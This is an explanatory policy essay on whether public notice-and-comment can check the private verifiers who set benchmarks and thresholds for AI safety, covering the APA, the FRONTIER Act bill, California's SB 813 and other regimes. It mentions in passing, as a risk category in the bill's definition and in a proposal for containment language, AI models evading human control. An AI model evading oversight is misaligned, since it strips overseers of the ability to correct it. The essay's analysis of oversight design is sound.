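# Can Public Notice-and-Comment Check Privately Drafted AI Standards?

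## How notice-and-comment works and what would count as a real check

Notice-and-comment is the procedure by which US federal agencies make most of their binding regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them, and then issues the final rule. Congress established the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and every American state now has its own version, as Yackee notes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019).

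Several laws and bills of 2026 rely on private organisations to verify that advanced AI is safe, and one proposed safeguard is a period of public comment. Governments license or designate these verifiers, which the statutes call "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), to assess AI developers or their models. A verifier needs a standard that sets out the benchmarks to run, the metrics for scoring them, the thresholds for passing, and the overall method. Verifiers write much of this themselves. The work is technical, but it affects people outside the industry. For example, if a school gives a chatbot to fourteen-year-olds, someone has to decide how many conversations about self-harm to test it on and how many bad answers are too many. If those numbers are too lax, the developer can pass even though the chatbot puts the children at risk.

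The government's own regulation, the licensing rule, covers who may be a verifier and what an application must contain. A comment period on that rule therefore does not cover the verifier standard, and much of the argument over whether the public has a say depends on distinguishing the two.

### From proposal to final rule

Section 553 of the APA governs federal notice-and-comment rulemaking; OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 553* has the current text. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and either give the substance of the proposed rule or describe the subjects and issues involved, so the statute does not strictly require a draft. In practice, Yackee writes, proposals used to be short and vague and are now often fully formed documents. Since 2023, the notice must also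 link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

The agency then opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the agency's own documents. Section 553 sets no length for the comment period. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the usual range, with 180 days or more for complex rules. Some agencies add a second round in which people can reply to each other's comments, but no law requires this.

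After the comment period closes, the agency must consider the relevant material and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In practice, these statements are no longer concise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, the agency had to process 700,000 comments, and the explanatory preamble ran to 200 pages. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and anyone with standing can then challenge it in court.

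Section 553 does not mention answering comments. That duty comes from the courts, and the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". A comment is significant if it raises a point important enough that a court will expect the agency to address it. One letter identifying a mistake in the agency's cost estimate probably meets that standard, even though a thousand letters that only express dislike of a rule may not.

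Courts also added the requirement that a final rule be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. The Department of Transportation (2024) attributes this doctrine to how little the APA prescribes. Without it, an agency could collect comments on one rule and adopt another that nobody had seen. However, if a comment persuades the agency to make a major change, the agency may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again, so commenters who seek major changes risk delaying the rule.

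A court can block enforcement of a rule because the agency failed to answer a single serious objection, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states, and had chosen the control measures by asking which level of spending would be most cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters warned that this level might change if some states dropped out. EPA's final rule said only that the plan would continue for whichever states remained. Litigation then removed 12 of the 23, which accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions that EPA had planned to address. By five votes to four, the Court suspended enforcement against the challengers, because EPA had given "no reasoned response" to the warning and so had probably failed to explain its rule reasonably.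 The order was interim, and it applied the Clean Air Act's own test, which is similar to the general test for agency rules.

It also shows the limits of that force, because the Court faulted EPA for failing to explain itself but did not order it to adopt what the commenters wanted. Nor can a court make an agency follow the majority of comments. The Office of the Federal Register warns that the process is "not like a ballot initiative". An agency may not base its rule on the number of comments for or against it, and must justify the rule from the evidence and arguments in the record. Yackee describes the public's legal position as a right to participate but "not the right to influence". The remedy for an unlawful rule is also in dispute. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA lets judges strike a rule down for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin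 Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

### What agencies can do without asking

Section 553 has large exemptions, including military and foreign affairs and matters of public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. More important for AI verifiers, it also exempts "interpretative rules" (an agency's reading of a law or regulation) and general statements of policy, which people usually call guidance. Guidance in theory binds nobody, but firms that want to avoid trouble read it closely.

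*Perez* shows how much an agency can do this way. In 2006 the Department of Labor concluded that mortgage-loan officers fell outside certain federal wage-and-hour protections, and in 2010 it concluded the opposite. It invited no comments either time, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. Justice Scalia, agreeing with the result, complained that an agency could write its regulations broadly and vaguely, then fill the gaps with interpretations that never go out for comment. His complaint rested on the deference that courts then gave to such interpretations. The Court has since cut back that deference, but agencies can still write vague rules and fill them in later. A short licensing rule that leaves every hard technical question to a later document would follow the same pattern.

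A rule sets terms for the future, usually for a whole class of people, whereas a licensing decision settles whether one applicant gets permission. The APA treats the grant of a licence as an order in an individual case, and section 553 does not apply to it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* likewise lists licensing decisions separately from rulemaking. So an agency could take comments on its licensing rule, answer all of them properly, and then approve a particular verifier, along with that verifier's thresholds and methods, without public comment. Section 553 also does not require the verifier to publish a draft of its standard, because the verifier is not a government agency, so that requirement would have to come from another statute.

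An agency may also skip notice and comment for good cause, which requires it to find the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and give its reasons. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024) acknowledges that comment periods take time and money. For some rules, the delay does more harm than the comments do good. Agencies that invoke the exemption often issue an interim final rule, which binds people immediately, and take comments afterwards.

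### Good cause since 2025

Agencies were already skipping comment before 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites an audit that found agencies published about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules without a prior proposal from 2003 to 2010. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 128 interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal among 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules. Outside the pandemic years, the numbers were small, between two and ten a year.

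*Access Denied* (2025), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives the best-known figure for the period since. It found that six science agencies allowed no public participation in 182 of the 591 rules (31 per cent) that they issued, rolled back or delayed between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That share is below the older figure of 44 per cent for non-major rules. The comparison is weak because the two counts cover different agencies and use different categories, but the 2025 total alone does not establish a sharp break.

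The reasons agencies give for skipping comment have changed more clearly. In April 2025 President Trump directed agency heads to repeal regulations they considered unlawful and to invoke good cause for doing so without comment. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* argues that agencies can repeal an unlawful rule without asking for comments, and that they have even less reason to ask if any challenge to the repeal would rest purely on legal arguments. Its author also recalls having been "leery" of an attempt to invoke good cause a year earlier. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, answer that an agency with a new reading of the law usually still has choices to make, such as whether to repeal only part of a rule, and that comments bear on those choices. They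 seem right, at least where no court has already struck the rule down. They also report that few agencies have used the theory. The Department of Energy went further in April 2025, when it repealed a showerhead regulation a week after an executive order directed it to and gave the order as its explanation.

Timing may matter more than any of these theories. In July 2025 EPA issued an interim final rule, arguing that steel plants could not yet comply with a 2024 emissions rule. Environmental groups sued the same month. By the time EPA responded to comments and finalised the rule in December, the interim version had been in force for months. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many such cases, dismissed the challenge to the interim version as moot, writing that it "could provide no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause.

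Agencies do not always replace an interim rule with a final one. According to an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, they never replaced 69 per cent of interim rules from the Obama years, or 82 per cent of those from the first Trump administration. Courts sometimes intervene. In 2026 a federal district court threw out much of an interim rule on immigration appeals, rejecting the government's claims that the rule was merely procedural or a matter of foreign affairs. The government has appealed.

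### Four tests

A comment period can exist on paper and still give the public very little. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Is the text that matters open to comment? For AI verifiers that means the thresholds and methods, not only the application form.
2. Can the people it affects understand the text and address it? A 100-word summary helps someone find a proposal. It won't help them dispute a benchmark.
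3. Must the drafter answer? For federal rules the courts enforce this duty. A private drafter has it only if a law or a contract imposes it.
4. Do comments ever change the text?

Federal law goes some way towards the first three for ordinary regulations, and guarantees nothing on the last.

Suppose a verifier drafts a test for medical chatbots. A model passes if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 2 per cent of 1,000 conversations, each consisting of one question and one answer. The verifier posts the entire draft in plain English and must answer serious objections in writing. A nurses' union objects that sick people go back and forth with a chatbot for an hour, and the dangerous advice may come forty minutes in. In a careful two-page reply, the verifier says that long conversations are expensive to score and that experts disagree about how to do it. It then adopts the draft with only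 two commas changed. The nurses could see the text, understood it, and got an answer. But the docket would look the same whether the verifier had considered their point in good faith and found it too expensive to act on, or had settled the test with its first clients before publishing anything.

For that reason, one unchanged standard proves little, and only a series of proceedings can show whether comments matter. A change doesn't prove that they matter either, because the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant federal rules before they become final, and the text can change at that stage for reasons unrelated to any comment. The useful evidence is a change that a commenter requested and the drafter probably would not have made otherwise.

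People who defend comment periods see them as an inexpensive way to catch mistakes, because anyone can comment, including people who know things the drafter doesn't. The Supreme Court has described the procedure as giving an agency "a chance to avoid errors and make a more informed decision". On this view, comments are useful even if they rarely change the outcome, because drafters are more careful from the start when they expect awkward public questions that could lead to court review.

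Sceptics think agencies usually decide before the comments arrive, and that the procedure therefore mainly produces legitimacy. They can cite Justice Thomas, who wrote in 2020 that notice and comment at least attempts a "surrogate political process" that takes some of the sting out of rulemaking by unelected officials. A process can do that without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

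Both views could be true of the same docket, depending on who comments. The commenters whose warning stopped EPA's ozone plan, at least temporarily, included state environmental departments and a cement industry association, which could dispute the agency's cost curves. A parent worried about a school chatbot has the same right to comment but is much less equipped to dispute an agency's analysis.

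## Which parts of AI verifier standards the laws open to comment

Under the two most detailed legal texts of 2026, a federal bill and a California statute, officials write the licensing rule and private applicants write the verifier standard. The public could comment on the licensing rule under the federal bill, and probably under the California statute too. Neither text provides for public comment on the benchmarks and thresholds that determine whether a model passes.

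### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of a larger plan, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license verifiers.

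Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would have to hire a verifier. The verifier's work would cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A school chatbot that gives fourteen-year-olds bad answers about self-harm falls outside this definition, and the bill leaves rules about such chatbots to the states.

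The verifier has to judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The definition gives no figures, so somebody has to decide how much help with building a weapon is too much for a model that also speeds up vaccine research, and then turn that decision into a benchmark and a number.

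Section 3(a) requires notice and comment under section 553 for every regulation under the bill, so the public could comment on the licensing rule. That rule covers conflicts of interest, verifiers' funding, application procedures and the grounds for losing a licence. The benchmarks, metrics and methods go into a plan that each applicant files. The applicant also proposes there how it will prescribe corrective action and keep its methods up to date as models change.

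The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that "every element" of the plan is adequate, and expert panels on particular catastrophic risks advise on the decision. No clause requires the Under Secretary to announce an application, publish the plan or take comments on it. Section 3(a) does not impose these requirements either, because a licence is not a regulation.

One clause could narrow it by requiring the licensing rule to also contain "minimum requirements for assessments", which would go out for comment. The Under Secretary could use these to require every verifier to use a certain method to test for biological risk, or to fail any model above a certain score. The public could object to the method and the score before either took effect.

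The bill requires less detail. The Under Secretary must only take existing best practices, frameworks and methods into account. The whole licensing rule is due within 180 days of enactment, far less than the three years that the fine-particle standard took. An office that does not exist yet and must write several regulations in that time will probably keep the requirements broad and leave the thresholds to applicants. The public could even lose its comment period, since agencies have sometimes cited a tight statutory deadline as good cause for skipping one.

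### What outsiders would see after the licence

Most outsiders would first learn about a verifier's methods from its reports. A verifier must report on its client, the developer, at least every six months and describe the methods it used. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill permits redactions only to the extent reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public version must describe and justify the redactions.

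Some redaction is sensible, because a full description of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. But "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover much of what a commenter would want to read. If a redaction seems too broad, the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review. A public interest group would have to persuade one of them to ask.

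The bill also exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law under which anyone can request government records. That list does not clearly include the applicant's plan, so an outsider might be able to obtain it by request. However, the Department of Commerce could withhold much of it under the Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, and the licence might already be in force by the time the plan was released.

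Developers would have a stricter duty to publish than verifiers. The bill requires "large" developers, a broader group than the very large ones, to publish their safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Redactions aside, a reader could look up a developer's own threshold and still not know which one its verifier applies.

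A verifier could also change its threshold after it is licensed. It can lose its licence for departing from its plan, but the plan includes a procedure for updating the benchmarks. The U.S. House of Representatives text leaves unclear whether a new threshold needs fresh approval from the Under Secretary. Commenters on the licensing rule could usefully ask for such a requirement.

States would have little room to add a comment period. The bill bars them from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside verification of catastrophic risk and disclosure of the "methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of testing. For example, a state could not order a developer to post the biological thresholds for its latest model and take comments on them. A state law that placed duties only on verifiers might still be allowed, since the bill's restriction applies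 to obligations on developers.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no further action listed by early September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing AI systems. The proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers lacked consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation.

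### California's statute

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the scheme it provides for does not exist yet. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the final text. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements and develop criteria for designating verifiers. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies that it will use. The agency must publish its own requirements and criteria, but it does not have to publish applications or consult anyone about them.

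The agency's approval would also cover less than the Under Secretary's. Under the federal bill, an official must find the applicant's methods adequate. Under the California criteria, the agency would consider whether the applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, employs people with enough expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The agency could therefore designate a capable and honest verifier without deciding whether the verifier's threshold for a dangerous model was strict enough.

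Earlier versions of the bill gave the state a much larger role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive official summaries. In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have received a presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. The June 2026 version would have created a state commission, with one seat for civil society and one for workers, to write two levels of standard. The minimum level would have tested compliance with state law, and the advanced level would have identified systems that went well beyond it. The final law has no commission and no state-written standards. The legislature also removed an express power to adopt regulations.

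California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would go through the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The Chamber warned that "quasi-regulatory standards" might develop outside the usual safeguards, including notice-and-comment. It opposed the bill unless the author amended it, so a business lobby was asking for the comment period. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might tie final adoption of the standards to the state Act, but the final law contains no such clause.

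The Act probably applies to part of the scheme anyway. It covers any standard of general application that a state agency adopts to carry out the law it administers, whatever the agency calls the standard. The designation criteria will apply to every applicant, so they look like a regulation under the Act. Only an express provision in a later statute can displace the Act, and SB 813 contains none. The agency would then have to allow at least 45 days for comment, summarise each objection, and explain what it changed in response or why it changed nothing. On paper, this duty to respond is stricter than the federal one.

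The agency could reply that SB 813 tells it to "publish" criteria and that the legislature removed the power to adopt regulations. That argument looks weak because any exemption must be express, but the issue may stay unresolved until the agency has a draft.

The state Act would not cover the thresholds in an individual application, because the applicant is not a state agency and a designation decides one applicant's case. If the agency required every verifier to use one of those thresholds, that threshold would be a standard of general application and the public could comment on it. An agency that wants to avoid the work of rulemaking therefore has a reason to leave thresholds to the applicants.

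SB 813 does require the agency to convene working groups to gather outside views on identifying standards and on the agency's own procedures, requirements and criteria. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate". Requiring engineers from competitors presumably stops one company from steering the outcome, but competitors can share an interest in a test that costs them little.

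The agency might well choose to give a nurses' union a seat. The statute requires the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature, but it does not require open meetings or replies to members' proposals.

A verifier reports every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It only has to supply "summaries" of its standards and methodologies, and it may redact them on grounds similar to those in the federal bill. The GovBuddy text does not require anyone to publish the report.

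The stakes are lower than in the federal bill because SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive.

### One threshold under both laws

To see where an outsider could intervene, suppose a verifier designs a test for biological risk. It recruits 60 people with no laboratory training, gives half of them access to the AI model, and asks everyone to attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in growing a dangerous pathogen. The model passes if the group with access completes at most 10 percentage points more of the tasks than the group without it.

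An association of hospital biosafety officers thinks this is too lax. Its members worry less about complete beginners than about people with a year or two of training, who may need only a few pieces of good advice. They want the verifier to test trained participants too, and they want a 5-point limit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the association would have these chances to object:

1. When the Under Secretary proposes the licensing rule, the association can comment and expect an answer to any significant point. The 10-point threshold does not exist yet, so it can only ask for something general, such as a requirement that biological tests include trained participants.
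2. When the verifier applies for a licence, the threshold is in its plan. The association has no right to see the plan or comment on it.
3. While an expert panel considers the application, the association has a voice only if one of its members sits on the panel. The licensing rule sets the procedure for forming panels, so the association could have asked for places at the first stage.
4. After the Under Secretary grants the licence, the association could try to challenge the decision in court. It would have to show that a licence granted to somebody else injured it, and it may still not know the threshold.
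5. When the developer publishes the first redacted report, the association may finally read about the 10 points. It can write to the verifier, the developer and the Under Secretary, and the bill does not oblige any of them to reply.
6. At any later time, the association can petition the Under Secretary to amend the minimum requirements, because section 553 gives interested people a right to petition for a rule. It can also argue that the verifier's methods are obsolete, which is a ground for revoking a licence. The bill does not entitle it to a decision on that argument.

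The first chance to comment is much the best, but it comes before there is a threshold to dispute. At the fifth, the association knows the most, but the verifier has already used the threshold. To use the first chance well, the biosafety officers would have to predict the weaknesses of tests that nobody has designed yet. Some experts could do that, but a patient group probably could not.

A lawsuit after a disaster would not help much either. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier that met its obligations and followed the regulations cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct under the bill. If the Under Secretary had approved the 10-point threshold, a victim would have almost no way to make the verifier defend that threshold in court.

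In California the association could comment on the designation criteria, assuming the state's Administrative Procedure Act applies. It could also ask for a seat on a working group, but both chances come before the threshold exists. When the verifier applied, the association could request the application under the state's public records law, but would probably face a trade-secret claim. The verifier's first annual report would arrive at least a year after designation, and its summary might read "controlled trial with novice participants" and omit the 10 points.

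California leaves room to challenge a verifier's threshold in court, which the federal bill mostly prevents. If a model contributed to an injury and its developer cited a clean audit, the audit would not settle the case, so the injured person's lawyers could argue that the verifier had set the threshold too high. They might also obtain the full test through court-ordered disclosure. The lawyers would examine the threshold seriously, since they would have every reason to attack it, but only after someone had been hurt.

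### Whether the Constitution requires more

Opponents of these schemes might argue that the Constitution forbids governments from leaving so much to private organisations. The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes that argument harder to win against the federal bill.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural health providers. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate the FCC resets every quarter. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to calculate the rate. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had passed too much of it on to the non-profit. It complained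 that in practice the FCC simply accepted the non-profit's figures.

The Court upheld the arrangement six to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the company assists the FCC under the FCC's rules, while the FCC keeps the authority to decide. An agency may rely on a private body's work if the body remains subordinate in this way.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would fit that description fairly well. The Under Secretary approves their plans, can require extra assessments and can revoke their licences. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier cannot itself stop the model, and only the Secretary can issue an emergency order.

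A challenger could still try to distinguish the two cases. Estimating a fund's expenses for the next three months is a narrower task than deciding when a model's benefits outweigh the risk of mass death, and a court might think a verifier exercises more real power than the telecommunications company did. The argument would be stronger if the Under Secretary approved plans without examining them, and weaker against SB 813, which doesn't require developers to use a verifier.

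In *Consumers' Research*, the Court asked who had the final authority and did not make public comment a condition of using private help. An Under Secretary could therefore satisfy the decision by reading every plan carefully, consulting the expert panels and approving the thresholds in private. For the public to comment on those thresholds, Congress or the Under Secretary will have to provide for it.

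### Other laws and plans

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, then hire a third party every year to check compliance.

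The auditor follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". State officials can see its report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary. The developer sets the risk thresholds, and the auditor checks whether it kept to the law and its own framework. The audit terms give outsiders no stage at which to challenge a threshold. Outsiders could still read the published framework and complain about it, which they could not do with an applicant's plan in California.

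Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, come closer to the school example. As they stood in July 2026, the Attorney General would adopt regulations setting professional standards for auditors of these products, and the state's Administrative Procedure Act would ordinarily require public comment on those regulations. But professional standards cover how auditors should behave, and they could still let each auditor choose how many conversations to test and how many bad answers to allow.

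Other states have proposals too. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 813, pointed to an Ohio bill on verifiers and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and complained that developers would face conflicting best practices. New York has an Assembly bill, A11636, and Virginia ordered a study in 2026. A study sets no thresholds, so the public has nothing to comment on yet, but this is an easy time for Virginia to decide that later drafts should go out for comment.

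The federal executive branch has moved faster than Congress through voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Standards that remain voluntary do not need a comment period. The timetable also leaves little room for one, since a 60-day comment period opening in early December would end after the January deadline.

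The government's framework for testing models before release is even harder for outsiders to comment on. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before public release. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding the details in early November, so outsiders could not dispute any pass mark in the framework.

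Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its named model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Section 553 would not bind a private authority, so the public could comment on its drafts only if its charter, a statute or a supervising agency provided for that. Public comment would therefore depend largely on whether the founders also copy FINRA's federal supervision.

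The table applies the first of the four tests to the regimes whose terms are clear enough to judge.

| Regime | Who writes the technical test, and who approves it | Is that text open to comment? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The applicant writes it; the Under Secretary approves it | No, except for any thresholds in the minimum requirements |
| California SB 813 | The applicant writes it; the agency designates the applicant | No; probably yes for the designation criteria |
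| Illinois SB 315 | The developer sets its thresholds; the auditor chooses its audit methods | No comment stage in the audit terms |
| Virginia study | Nobody yet | Nothing to comment on yet |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Section 553 does not require it while they stay voluntary |
| Federal testing framework | The government, in an unpublished document | No |
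| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The authority, if its founders set it up | Only if a charter, statute or supervising agency provides for it |

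## Theories of why comment should or should not restrain private drafters

A legislature could close the gap in either law by requiring verifiers to publish their draft thresholds and take comments on them. It is harder to say whether this would restrain the verifiers. Scholars have argued for decades about how well comment restrains federal agencies, and their arguments mostly depend on who has the resources to supply information and who can punish a drafter that ignores it.

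### Information, alarms and reasons

The usual argument for comment is that outsiders know things the drafter doesn't. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, thinks the ordinary federal procedure gathers this knowledge well and fairly cheaply. It also makes rules more acceptable to the people subject to them, because the agency has to respond to their points. This works only if the people with the knowledge comment and the drafter has some reason to use what they send.

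McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), see administrative procedure as a way for politicians to control agencies. Legislators don't have time to watch every agency, but the people who expect to benefit from a law will watch on their behalf and complain if the agency strays. McCubbins and colleagues call this a "fire alarm".

Legislators need warning before an agency's decision takes effect, because they often can't undo it afterwards. The biological-risk test, for example, compares novices who have access to an AI model with novices who don't. Suppose the House wants to fail any model that raises novices' task completion rate by more than 2 percentage points, the Senate prefers a limit of 6, and the president prefers 10. They compromise on 5 but leave the number out of the statute, and the agency adopts 8. The House and Senate would both like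 to return to 5, but the president prefers 8 and vetoes their bill. No bill can change a limit between 2 and 10, because the House would block any increase and the president would veto any decrease. If the agency must first propose the limit of 8 and wait, legislators can object or attach a condition to its budget while the old policy is still in force.

Procedure can also favour the groups a law's sponsors wanted to help. For example, a company has to prove that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas for many chemicals someone else has had to prove danger. This difference matters when evidence is thin. An agency also depends less on what industry tells it if it can pay for its own research or subsidise poorly organised groups.

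However, McCubbins and colleagues illustrate the theory with formal rulemaking, which includes a trial-type hearing and cross-examination of witnesses. Ordinary notice-and-comment is quicker and reveals less. Asimow doubts that it protects a law's original bargain. Opponents of the law can comment as easily as its supporters, so the procedure helps whoever is best organised when the draft comes out. Commenters' complaints also go to the current legislature, which may not want what the legislature that passed the law wanted.

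Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the theory on a reform of physician fees in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though one reform can't settle the matter.

A more modest argument is that comment forces the drafter to give reasons. A drafter that must answer objections in writing can't easily rely on a reason it would be embarrassed to publish, and a court can check the answer, as the Supreme Court did with EPA's ozone plan. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, point out that the duty to consider comments is enforceable only if somebody can sue, and that public interest groups couldn't until courts relaxed standing rules in the 1970s.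 Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish*, thinks lawyers overstate how far procedure prevents capture even today.

### Who can afford to comment

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gives a reason to expect that many people with something to say will not comment. He argues that a large group may not act on a shared interest, even if all its members are rational and agree on what they want. Each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to provide it, and one member's help makes almost no difference to the result.

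Suppose a verifier proposes a lax threshold. A stricter one would cost one firm $50 million and spare each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of a harm they would value at $5 million. That reduction in risk is worth $5 to each person, or $50 million in total. A serious technical comment, with experts and test runs, costs $200,000.

A comment costs $200,000, which is 0.4 per cent of the $50 million the firm has at stake, so the firm gains by commenting if this raises its chance of keeping the lax threshold by more than 0.4 percentage points. Most competent comments would probably do that. None of the ten million people will pay for a comment alone, because even one that was certain to succeed would return only $5 to each of them. If they split the cost evenly, each would owe 2 cents, but collecting the money would cost far more than that per person, and anyone asked can refuse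 and hope that the others pay. The firm therefore writes the only comment, even though both sides have $50 million at stake.

The result is much the same with several firms. If five firms each had $10 million at stake, any one of them could still profitably pay for the whole comment if it improved their odds by more than 2 percentage points. Small groups like this can sometimes act without any special arrangement, though Olson expected their largest members to pay more than their share of the cost.

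Suppose a consumer group tries to pool contributions. If 2 per cent of the ten million give $1 each, it has its $200,000. A purely self-interested person still wouldn't give, because that dollar would have to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points to pay for itself. The money has to come from people who care about more than their own $5, or from an organisation that already has income. For example, a nurses' union with 100,000 members could use $2 from each member's compulsory dues, or a patients' association could use the profits from its conference.

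Olson thought that most large lobbies did their lobbying as a by-product of their other activities. Once such an organisation exists, it can pay for a comment to counter the firm's. But whether a group has such an organisation depends on how easy it was to organise for other reasons, so nurses have unions while fourteen-year-olds don't.

Olson's account is incomplete, because many people support causes out of conscience. Wagner and colleagues quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed in 1980 that EPA had faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry. A weaker version of Olson's argument seems more accurate: public interest groups exist, but they can afford to take part in only some disputes and have to pick ones their donors will understand.

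### Information capture

Donors are least likely to understand a highly technical fight. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term "information capture" for one side gaining control of a rule through the volume and complexity of what it submits. Appeal courts often limit the length of briefs, but anyone can send an agency as many pages as they like, and the agency has to consider them all. The sender doesn't pay for the time the agency or anyone else spends reading them. Court rulings also encourage people to submit too much.

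If the firm in the earlier example files 3,000 pages and the nurses' union has to spend another $300,000 to check them, the union's comment costs $500,000. It then has to improve the odds by one percentage point, rather than 0.4, to be worth the money to the ten million people. It probably still is. But the union's leaders must explain to members why their dues pay for disputes over statistical details in an appendix, and at some point they will stop. According to Wagner, groups may drop out halfway through a rulemaking for this reason. The officials are then left with a record that favors the firm, and only the firm is threatening to sue.

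Information capture can happen without corruption, even to officials who are determined to resist industry, and firms can cause it just by being thorough. In older theories of capture, by contrast, industries won officials over with contributions or the promise of future jobs.

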